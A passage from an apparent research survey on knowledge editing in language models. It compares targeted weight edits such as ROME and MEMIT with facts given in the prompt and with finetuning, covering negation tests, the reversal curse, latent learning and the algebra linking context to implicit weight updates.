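The rule makes fairly definite predictions about rewording. These models read from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" depends only on the words up to and including her name. Rewording the text after the name doesn't change the key. Adding text before the name changes it somewhat, and using a different name for the same person may change it a lot.

If a question refers to her only as the star of one of her films, no token produces a key like hers, and the edit adds almost nothing. The model may still work out whom the question is about, but if it does so only after the edited layer, the edit can't use that information. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

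Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured how much keys in Llama-2 change when the prompt changes. On a similarity scale where the original key scores 1, keys for rephrased names mostly scored below 0.4, and some were no closer to the original than random keys were. When 512 tokens of unrelated text came before the prompt, keys scored between 0.2 and 0.9.

ROME's success rate fell accordingly, from 100% on the original prompts to 90% with the long context and 61% with rephrased names, such as "Republic of Slovenia" when the edit used "Slovenia". This fits the low score for aliases that Yao and colleagues found on an older model. Rephrased names probably worked as often as they did because the push is strong. If an edit makes "English" nearly certain, even 40% of the push may be enough to produce that answer.

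Keys can also be too similar. The key for Michael Jordan was close to the key at "Kobe" in a sentence about career assists, so an edit about one player is likely to affect the other.

ROME's success rate on CounterFact's own paraphrases depends on the measure. Meng and colleagues used a lenient test, which required only that the model find the new answer more probable than the old one, and ROME passed 96% of the paraphrases on GPT-2 XL. Yan and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top choice, and ROME passed only 64% on Llama-2.

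### The argument from adversarial attacks

In the standard example of an adversarial attack, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a panda. An attacker then adds faint noise, calculated from the network's gradients, and the classifier labels the photograph a gibbon, though it looks the same to a person. The attack works because networks contain shortcuts, through which a small change can have a large effect on the output even though it has nothing to do with what pandas or gibbons look like.

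Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that targeted editing works like an adversarial attack. Both methods search for the smallest change that forces a chosen output, one in the input and the other in the parameters. Because shortcuts exist, such a search is likely to find them. A model that simply outputs "English" after Darrieux's name satisfies the editing objective just as well as one that takes English to be her language.

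The comparison fits best at the step where ROME searches for $v_*$. ROME runs gradient descent on a long vector to produce one target output, much as attackers compute adversarial noise, except that the vector is in a hidden layer rather than in the pixels. The search also resembles optimising a string to put in a prompt. If the argument is right, a targeted edit has more in common with such a string than with training on documents, even though it changes the weights.

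ROME has some protection against crude shortcuts, because the value has to work after many random prefixes and mustn't change what sort of thing the subject is. Edited models can also write text that goes beyond the target word. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare such samples with text from a constrained form of finetuning, and the volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact. This is some evidence that $v_*$ carries meaning, although a strong push towards "medicine" might also make "physician" and "vaccine" more likely.

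### Four tests with "is" and "is not"

Liu and colleagues complain that tests of edit success never include questions about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong. They therefore added "not" to the sentence used for the edit, the test prompt, or both. They tried nine editing methods on two models, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, and counted an answer only if it matched the edit's target token for token.

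These results are for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Multi-CounterFact is a version of the dataset that the Darrieux example comes from, and Wiki-CounterFact is a separate set of false facts.

| Sentence used for the edit | Test prompt | Target produced, Multi-CounterFact | Target produced, Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... is English" | "... is" | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| "... is English" | "... is not" | 69.4% | 6.2% |
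| "... is not English" | "... is not" | 97.8% | 73.7% |
| "... is not English" | "... is" | 81.5% | 43.6% |

A model that believed Darrieux's mother tongue was English should not put "English" after "is not". On Multi-CounterFact, the edited model made this kind of mistake 69.4% of the time, and the rates for the other eight methods were between 67% and 77%. When the edit used the negated sentence instead, the model still usually gave "English" as her mother tongue. Liu and colleagues conclude that the words between the name and the answer have very little effect, both when the edit is made and when it is tested.

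### Why "not" comes too late

Part of this result follows from the architecture. Under causal attention, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", the "not" comes after the name, so it can't affect anything the model computes at the name. The key at "Darrieux" is therefore identical with and without the "not", and the edited layer adds the same push towards "English". Negation can only have an effect at later positions, where attention collects information from the name.

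But this is also true of facts that the model learned in training. An unedited model retrieves "French" at Darrieux's name whatever comes next, so a key that ignores "not" isn't a sign of a shortcut. The relevant test is whether the later computation overrules an edited fact less often than an ordinary one.

The edits made with negated sentences are harder to interpret. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes "English" the top continuation of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". Thousands of languages aren't her mother tongue, and merely learning that English is one of them wouldn't make a model much more likely to predict "English" than "German" or "Welsh". To satisfy the objective, the vector more or less has to promote the word "English" itself, so it is unsurprising that the word also appears after "is". This is a fair criticism of the objective, but we can infer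 little from it about how deep an ordinary, positive edit goes.

### Would an unedited model do any better?

Liu and colleagues report no negation results for the unedited models or for models given the false fact in the prompt. Both omissions matter because language models are bad at negation even without edits.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, provide something close to the missing baseline for unedited models. They took questions that a model answers correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and added a negation. The eight models they tested repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model in the table, had the highest rate. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%.

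The resemblance between 71% and MEMIT's 69.4% is partly luck. Yoon and colleagues used questions instead of sentence completions, four forms of negation, and a looser standard for what counts as the same answer. On individual datasets, Llama's rate ranged from 57% to 87%. Still, these results make it hard to treat 69.4% as proof that something is wrong with edited facts in particular.

Sentence completion gives similar results. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts like "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models sometimes complete with "bird". Given one right and one wrong candidate, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right one higher 95.2% of the time without negation and 50.5% with it, which is about chance. Negation shifted the model toward the right answer in 97.4% of cases, but usually not far enough. Switching off attention in the later layers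 raised the score to 67.8%, so some of those layers were counteracting the negation. Seo and colleagues found a comparable drop in a different task, identifying false answers, where Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% once the answers contained "not".

There is still reason to expect edited facts to do worse than ordinary ones under negation. Yoon and colleagues found that models handle negation largely by reducing attention to the words that supply the original answer ("Spain", in their example) and promoting another candidate of the same type. This fails when the original answer has too much support, and models repeated an answer more often the more confident they had been in it. Targeted edits can produce extreme confidence. On GPT-2 XL, ROME gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the unedited model had given the true answers 0.045. An edited fact may therefore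 resist negation just as any fact would if the model were that confident in it. Comparing edited and unedited facts at the same level of confidence would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done this.

For facts in the prompt, there is not even an approximate baseline. Liu and colleagues leave out methods that put facts in the prompt because they count them as retrieval rather than editing. A model that has just read "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" might well also complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

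The Wiki-CounterFact results don't fit well with the claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. On Llama, MEMIT's score falls from 69.4% to 6.2% when the prompts are negated, and that is typical of the nine methods, whose negated scores range from 4.2% to 8.2%. An edit can evidently force a new answer most of the time and still rarely produce it when the prompt says "not". On CounterFact's looser measure of efficacy, though, MEMIT scores 80.3% on the negated prompts, so the model usually gave some third answer but still ranked the new one above the old. Liu and colleagues note that the edits were less successful on this dataset to begin with, and take that as a sign of tension between forcing an output and respecting meaning, but this doesn't explain why MEMIT's score fell so far under negation.

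### Judging the statement true or false

The other test addresses the question more directly. Liu and colleagues combined each prompt and its target answer into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told the edited model to act as a strict fact-checker and answer only "True" or "False". After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time.

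Causal attention can't explain a failure here, because the name is in the statement and the edit therefore takes effect. The model only has to compare what it retrieves with the word "English" a few tokens later. That should be easy if $v_*$ represents a native language, but if $v_*$ mainly raises the probability of saying "English", it doesn't help when the answer has to be "True".

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) used ordinary finetuning to teach eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, with ten paraphrases of each. Every model learned to recognise a fact as true before it could produce it. Edited models show the reverse pattern, producing answers that they then reject. This contrast is probably the strongest evidence for the attack view.

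This view needs some qualification, because the gap between producing the new answer and judging it true varies a lot. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT scored 98.2% for producing the answer and 64.6% for judging it true, while AlphaEdit scored 95.6% and 76.5%. In a few of the Qwen results, the model accepted the new statements more often than it produced the new answers. With EMMET on the MQuAKE dataset, for example, it produced 38.2% of the answers and accepted 74.1% of the statements.

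The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. The correct answer to every test statement was "True", so a model that had become more likely to answer "False" in general would appear to disbelieve the edits. Such a shift is quite possible after 2,000 consecutive edits. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by including false statements that the model had to reject. They also let their models reason before answering.

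Liu and colleagues also sensibly dropped any statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, since it is uninformative. But they kept statements that went from "True" to "False" and counted them as failures. This lowers the accuracy by an unknown amount and means that the 93.4% and the 37.3% cover different sets of facts.

### What becomes of the original fact

If an edit works like an adversarial attack, the original fact should still be in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing what they were. They trained a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that deletes some of the weights in an edited matrix. The same mask had to restore the original answers for 3,000 different edits, while deleting few weights and leaving the model's other behaviour unchanged.

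The mask worked on edits it hadn't been trained on. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, deleting 10% of the edited layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of unseen cases. Across the other combinations of ROME or MEMIT with three models, the figure was between 68% and 79%. ROME's success rate on new edits fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was kept in place during editing.

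Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edited answer comes to outrank the original. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the original one. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it. That would explain why the related facts don't change, and it is what the attack view predicts. The same set of weights supports edits about entirely different subjects, so the edits look more like uses of a common exploit than like thousands of separately learned facts.

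However, the mask deletes whole weights, not just the change the edit made to them. Some of the reversals may happen because the mask reduces the edited layer's output, which lets other layers supply the answer. Those reversals would still mean that the original fact had survived, but they would be weaker evidence for a shared mechanism.

The original fact can also survive finetuning, not just targeted edits. When Davidson and colleagues finetuned their models on a changed version of a fact, the models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted both the new and old answers as true. None of the finetuning documents said that the old answer was wrong.

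Finetuning and in-context editing also rely on attention. Cao and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers under ROME, MEMIT, finetuning and in-context editing. In all four, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the original. Their method measures contributions without testing causes, and they averaged over successful edits only. Even so, the results suggest that a fact in the prompt and a fact edited into the weights override the original answer in rather similar ways, at least in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2.

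### Replies from editing researchers

Recent papers on editing accept much of the criticism. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists among the field's unsolved problems "superficial editing", in which methods change a model's output without necessarily changing the underlying knowledge. It also lists tying every edit to a subject's name as a limitation. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes methods like ROME and MEMIT as especially prone to overfitting on the subject, and attempts to fix this as still unsatisfactory. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since one of their nine methods, MEMIT-LTI, is a MEMIT variant from a paper on overfitting, and it reduced negation failures on Llama only from 69.4% to 66.9%.

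A more hopeful reply is that this is an engineering problem. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) separates what an edit writes from its address, the set of activations that trigger it. In ROME's update, the address is the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$, which isn't trained to tell paraphrases from neighbouring prompts. ALOE trains the address on paraphrases of each fact and on other questions about the same subject, so an edit to someone's birthplace should respond to rewordings of the birthplace question and stay inactive when the question is about their employer.

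On streams of 839 to 1,301 edits, ALOE produced the new answer on at least 95.5% of the original prompts and left at least 98.1% of unrelated outputs unchanged, but it succeeded on only 22% to 47% of paraphrases. The trained trigger averaged 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for rewordings, so most rewordings never activated the edit. AlphaEdit produced the new answer on about 80% of the CounterFact paraphrases on Llama-3.1, but it also changed two thirds of the answers that should have stayed the same.

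## The view that models reason better with facts in the prompt than with facts in the weights

A targeted edit has an effect only when the question triggers it, so it often fails when the question uses an alias or an indirect description. A sentence in the prompt needs no trigger because attention can draw on it from any later position. If the prompt states that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the model can use that statement whether the question mentions Darrieux, film stars or Germanic languages. If the prompt also states that a theatre hires only native speakers of English, the model can combine the two statements and conclude that she meets that requirement.

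A model has to recall a fact stored in its weights before it can combine it with other facts, and recall depends on cues. Training on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" teaches the model to produce "English" after her name. A question asking for a film star whose mother tongue is English doesn't contain her name as a cue. So the model should draw more of the inferences that follow from a false fact when the fact is in the prompt, at least while it remains there.

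### The reversal curse

The best-known evidence comes from *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and the description in the same order.

When the name had come first in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for 50.0% of names but the right name for 0.0% of descriptions. When the description had come first, it gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for 0.1% of names. The correct name was no more probable than a random one, so there was no sign of even partial learning. Larger models, a question-and-answer format and extra facts shown in both orders did not help. But models easily reversed such facts when the original sentence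 was in the prompt.

Ordinary knowledge seems to have the same weakness. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. It knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. (This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.)

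The likely cause is that these models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. Training on a sentence that begins with Barrington's name changes what the model predicts after her name, but not what it predicts after the title of her film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training on each text backwards as well as forwards, with names left intact. The curse therefore comes from how the models are trained and is not an unavoidable result of keeping facts in weights.

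### The same facts, read or trained

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either finetuned the model on a set of documents or pasted the documents into its prompt, then asked it about things the documents implied but did not state. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in earlier training.

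| Facts | Inference tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | From the description to the name | Near ceiling in the prompt, near zero after finetuning |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | "glon are less dangerous than femp" | Better in the prompt, by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | "All troff are yomp" | Much better in the prompt, though finetuning beat chance |
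| A hierarchy of 110 renamed animals and objects | Reversals and syllogisms | Moderately better in the prompt |
| The same hierarchy | Everything that follows from a category's one stated fact | Hard by either route |

The near-zero score in the first row is below the 25% that guessing among four names would get. The finetuned model always favored names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description. The score therefore partly measures this bias and understates how much the model had learned.

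Finetuning also did better when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. In the hierarchy, the finetuned model reversed some relations correctly, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. If the training set includes the fact that eagles have wings, a model might associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

The prompt's advantage also depended on the model and the material. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on the hierarchy's syllogisms with the documents in its prompt than after finetuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense made the full-size model's in-context answers much worse. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference.

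### Why training leaves implications unlearned

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a general account of these failures. The term comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. The paper argues that neural networks mostly fail to learn in this way during training, when the information is of no use to them at the time but could be useful later.

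Let $x$ be a text, $t$ a question and $f(x,t)$ the answer. Suppose that a model trains on $x$ = "Plato taught Aristotle", with $t$ = "Who did Plato teach?" and the answer "Aristotle". There is another question, $t'$ = "Who taught Aristotle?", that the same text would answer. The account predicts success in three of the four possible cases:

| | $x$ in the prompt | $x$ not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
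| Who did Plato teach? | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Succeeds | Fails |

The model has the information and can reason with it when it appears in the prompt. But training on $t$ didn't store the fact in a form the model can use for $t'$.

To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on 20,000 relations between invented entities and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. The models still failed on the 200 reversals they hadn't seen. In a second test, models learned thousands of codebooks that each paired 40 symbols with other symbols. The researchers included some pairs in the codebooks' definitions but left them out of every encoding exercise. The models could recite the definitions, but they could encode with these pairs only when the definition was in the prompt.

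Putting the relevant training document back into the prompt largely solved both problems. The researchers chose the document themselves, so this doesn't test whether a search tool would have found it. The method worked well only for models whose training data included documents that showed a fact together with its use. Without such examples, models with the right document in the prompt got about 12% of the held-out reversals and 6% of the held-out encodings. Models therefore have to learn how to reason from text in the prompt, and they store that skill in their weights.

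### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures of retrieval. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of fictional countries. The first copy's training data gave each fact only as a statement, "The capital of A is B". The second copy's data also gave it in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, always as plain statements.

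Both copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the first copy was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. The first copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts.

The earlier training worked even when its facts were false. After training that paired countries with the wrong capitals, the model later retrieved 64% of the new, correctly taught capitals from the list form, so the earlier training had evidently taught it a way of answering.

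Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the activations just before the answer. Replacing those of the list prompt with those of the statement prompt raised the first copy's score on list prompts from 0.0% to 96.3%, and the opposite swap cut its score on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. So a model that can't produce an implanted fact in some new form may still have learned it. The result probably matters less for large models, whose training already covered most forms of question. Also, all of these prompts asked for the trained fact itself, and none required an inference.

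In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested inference by finetuning models on new biomedical facts, for example that a certain gene is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets that gene. They then asked questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. Llama-3.1-8B recalled 98.6% of the single facts but answered only 18.2% of the two-step questions correctly.

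The researchers copied the model's activations at the starting entity from one layer to another while it worked on a two-step question. This added no information, yet the score rose to 45.8% with the best choice of layers. They conclude that finetuning can store a fact in layers where later reasoning doesn't use it. Because 45.8% comes from the best layers, it is an upper limit for this repair, and more than half of the failures have another explanation or a more complicated one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also attributes failures to a mismatch between layers. A larger model may not help. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models of every size tested recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on two-step questions about people held out of the multi-step training.

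### Edits in a model that reasons before it answers

The studies discussed so far put facts into the weights by ordinary training. Ren and colleagues compared targeted weight edits with a retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which looks up the new fact in a store of texts and puts it in the prompt. The models they tested included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They made one edit at a time, using facts from a question set called ZsRE, and had another model judge the full written answers.

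| Method | Reliability (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 |

Reliability here is well below the near-perfect scores in many editing papers. Those papers often test whether the model predicts each word of the correct answer when given the words before it, whereas Ren and colleagues had the model write the whole answer unaided.

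GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps new facts in an external store, as internal activations rather than text. Its portability is no better than the unedited model's. Keeping a fact outside the weights evidently isn't enough to improve portability, and the benefit of SCR seems to come from giving the model the fact as a sentence.

The gap in reasoning may be smaller than the table suggests. For both ROME and SCR, portability is half of reliability, so much of SCR's lead could come from ROME edits that never worked. Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, are stronger evidence against editing. Single edits with AlphaEdit and ROME succeeded 83% and 80% of the time on that model, but portability was only 10% and 9%. SCR's portability was 48% with ten facts in its store. In-context editing also beat targeted edits on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests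 whether a model also picks up the consequences of an edit.

Ren and colleagues report that the edited reasoning model often starts with the new answer and then reasons its way back to the original one. One edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model wrote that Hornax was the name of the star and concluded, correctly, that the constellation was Hercules.

Another edit made Dagobert, a Frankish king, the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The model wrote "Dagobert?", then an objection to that answer, and ended with an earlier Frankish king, Clovis I, who is neither the edited answer nor the original one. The edit had apparently moved Eteocles into Frankish history without making Dagobert the model's final answer. The researchers published only a few such cases and didn't count how often each kind occurs.

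A plausible explanation is that the edit makes one word very likely at one point, and a short answer ends there. A reasoning model continues for hundreds of words, and unedited knowledge can enter the text at any of them. The model then reads that knowledge as context. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a similar reversion in ordinary models. After an edit about who is president of the United States, adding "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" to the prompt brought back the original answer. In *CRANE* (2026), when a picture contradicted an edit, models that reason about images rejected the edit even though it had been stored correctly.

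This seems to be a weakness of targeted edits, not of storing facts in the weights in general. The facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted by training on synthetic documents mostly survived long reasoning.

### A geometric account of the side effects

Ren and colleagues also propose a reason why edits damage unrelated abilities. Across many inputs, a layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let $\sigma_k$ be the singular value for direction $k$, measured over $n$ inputs, so that the typical variation in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the activations by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

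$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A shift of 0.5 is minor in a direction that normally varies by 10 ($R_k = 0.05$), but large in one that normally varies by 0.01 ($R_k = 50$). In the second case, later layers may receive activations unlike any in training. If successive edits cause shifts in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The argument assumes that some directions have very little variation, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed as edits accumulate. Measurements support the first assumption. The third fails after many edits, when the low-variation directions drift quickly. But Ren and colleagues think the drift makes the damage worse.

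It is less clear that $R_k$ predicts harm. Over a series of edits, larger values were associated with lower portability for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of -0.86 and -0.81), but for AlphaEdit the correlation was 0.35 and not significant. After a single edit to the DeepSeek model, the average $R_k$ was in the hundreds and almost the same for AlphaEdit and ROME in most of the layers measured. Yet after 100 edits, the model's average score on mathematics tests had fallen from 53.5% to 53.1% with AlphaEdit and to 0% with ROME. A large relative change in a direction that the model barely uses may not matter. The researchers call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. It concerns collateral damage and doesn't explain why a model fails to draw the consequences of one successful edit.

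### Reasoning from a premise without believing it

The main reply to this view is that a model can also reason well from a statement it only supposes to be true. A physics student who reads "Suppose that gravity follows an inverse cube law" can work out what would happen to the planets without believing any of it. A model that reads a false statement about Darrieux and correctly answers "Germanic" may be doing the same. Some of the experiments explicitly require this. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out the implications of single sentences, they told it to use only logic and language, "regardless of whether the entities in question actually exist".

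In most of these experiments, the new facts also don't conflict with anything the model already believes. For example, it has no prior belief about whether femp are more dangerous than glon. An implanted falsehood, however, usually contradicts a fact the model already knows. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that when the prompt contradicts a model's memory, the phrasing of the question or unrelated text can substantially change whether the model follows the prompt or its memory.

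A model's failure to draw an inference from an implanted fact is also weak evidence that the belief is shallow, because the standard for depth is genuine knowledge, which has the same gaps. GPT-4 learned who Tom Cruise's mother is in ordinary training, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is. In that respect, an implanted fact that works in only one direction resembles real knowledge more than a perfectly reversible prompted fact does. Two-step reasoning is a fairer test, but the same questions should be asked about real facts the model learned in training, and few of these studies include that comparison.

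The evidence supports the view that models can usually do more with a fact they have just read than with one they learned from a few sentences of training. This doesn't mean they accept the fact. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, prompted models dropped their falsehoods after a warning, which suggests that models often don't accept what they read in a prompt.

### Better training narrows the gap

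The advantage of the prompt shrinks when the training data spell out what a fact implies. Lampinen and colleagues put their training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the finetuning data. Models finetuned on the larger set did about as well on the celebrity reversals as models with all the documents in the prompt, and better on many of the other tests. The weights can evidently support these inferences if the training text includes them, which fits the results for synthetic document finetuning.

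The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which consequences to write out. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of facts and wrote out consequences for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than it did with plain finetuning.

The alternative was to train the model, by rewarding correct answers, to search its memory in writing before answering. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt, and the skill carried over to the second set of facts. This fits the view that models reason better with facts in context, because writing down a recalled fact brings it from the weights into the context.

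Strict reversals remained hard because the model could not get from a description back to a name through a series of easy recollections. It had to guess names and check each one against its memory, and its checks were unreliable. It scored well above chance but far below a model with the facts in its prompt.

The two routes can also work together. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested questions that require two facts. When a search tool had to find the sentences stating both facts among 200,000 irrelevant ones, the model answered correctly 68% of the time. When the model had learned the facts in training and the prompt supplied only the first sentence, it combined the two facts 96% of the time.

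## The view that prompts and weight changes differ in degree, not in kind

A model can combine a fact from its prompt with one from its weights because both end up as numbers in the residual stream. Some researchers treat prompting and changing the weights as versions of one process. On this view, a prompt acts like a weight change that lasts only until the prompt is cleared, and enough of either could produce a belief of any depth.

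Unlike the other views, this one starts from a theorem. The theorem is correct but less relevant to belief than it first appears.

### A prompt rewritten as a weight change

Within a transformer block, attention runs first and the MLP second, so the context can affect the MLP only by changing its input. Let $A(x)$ be the vector that reaches the MLP at token $x$ without context, and $A(c,x)$ the vector that reaches it when context $c$ precedes $x$. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$.

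Now suppose that we delete the context and want to change $W$ so that the MLP behaves as if the context were still there. The change $\Delta W$ has to satisfy

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(c,x)$$

Subtracting $WA(x)$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W\,A(x) = W[A(c,x) - A(x)]$, and one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(c,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^T}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

This works because multiplying it by $A(x)$ produces $A(x)^TA(x)$, which cancels the denominator.

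Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived this formula and proved that it gives the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The change has rank one, and the equality is exact under two mild conditions: $A(x)$ must not be zero, and the MLP must start with a weight matrix. In real transformers, a skip connection also carries attention's output past the MLP, so a second change must add $A(c,x) - A(x)$ to the MLP's final bias.

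The original analysis covered only the last token and the first block, and its skip connections didn't quite match the standard design. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended it to every token position, every block and the usual form of layer normalisation. They tested the extension only on small transformers that solve linear regression problems.

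Newer models such as Gemma and Llama have no biases to adjust. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that changes to other parameters can reproduce the prompt's effect, and tested this on Google's Gemma 3. They asked the model to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and recomputed the weights before every token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model with altered weights chose the same token as the original at every step. With the lower precision that models normally run at, it agreed 87.5% of the time until the researchers switched to a more stable version of the formula.

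### The two-dimensional example again

In the earlier example, $W$ was the identity matrix, and a targeted edit made Darrieux's key, $(1,0)$, retrieve $(0,1)$, "English". Now suppose that nobody edits the weights, but a sentence in the context gives her mother tongue as English and moves the MLP's input at her name from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The formula then gives the same matrix as the targeted edit, with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

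ROME's formula becomes the formula for the implicit update if the covariance matrix is the identity, the key is $A(x)$ and the new value is $WA(c,x)$. (ROME changes the MLP's second matrix and the implicit update changes its first, but the algebra is the same.) Dherin and colleagues suggest that editing methods like ROME act on the same mechanism that models use to adapt to a prompt.

But the similarity holds for only one token, because a different implicit update applies at the next. A targeted edit stays in the model's saved weights and affects every later input. The implicit update is a mathematical description of one token in one context, and the model never computes or stores it.

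Suppose that the same sentence about Darrieux precedes a question about another French film star, and then a question that refers to Darrieux only by an indirect description. Attention should ignore the sentence in the first case and use it in the second. With invented numbers:

| Token | MLP input without the context | MLP input with the context | Implicit update | Output if the first row's update stayed in place |
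|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darrieux's name | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Another French star | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | None | $(0, 1.4)$ |
| An indirect description of Darrieux | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-0.36&0.48\\1.08&-1.44\end{pmatrix}$ | $(0, -0.2)$ |

The last column gives the results of storing the update. The output for the other star is no longer "French", and the description of Darrieux fails to produce "English". With the sentence in the context, all three outputs are correct. The algebra therefore also reflects the prompt's advantage in reasoning, since the prompt produces a new update for every token. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, for transformers in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly.

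### Does equal form mean equal depth?

The formula holds for any context, whether gibberish or a persuasive argument, and for any weights, including the random weights of a model before training. If a model reads the sentence about Darrieux and replies that the sentence is wrong, a weight change can reproduce that reply too. Since an equivalent weight change exists whether a model believes a false statement, plays along with it or objects to it, the existence of such a change can't be evidence of belief.

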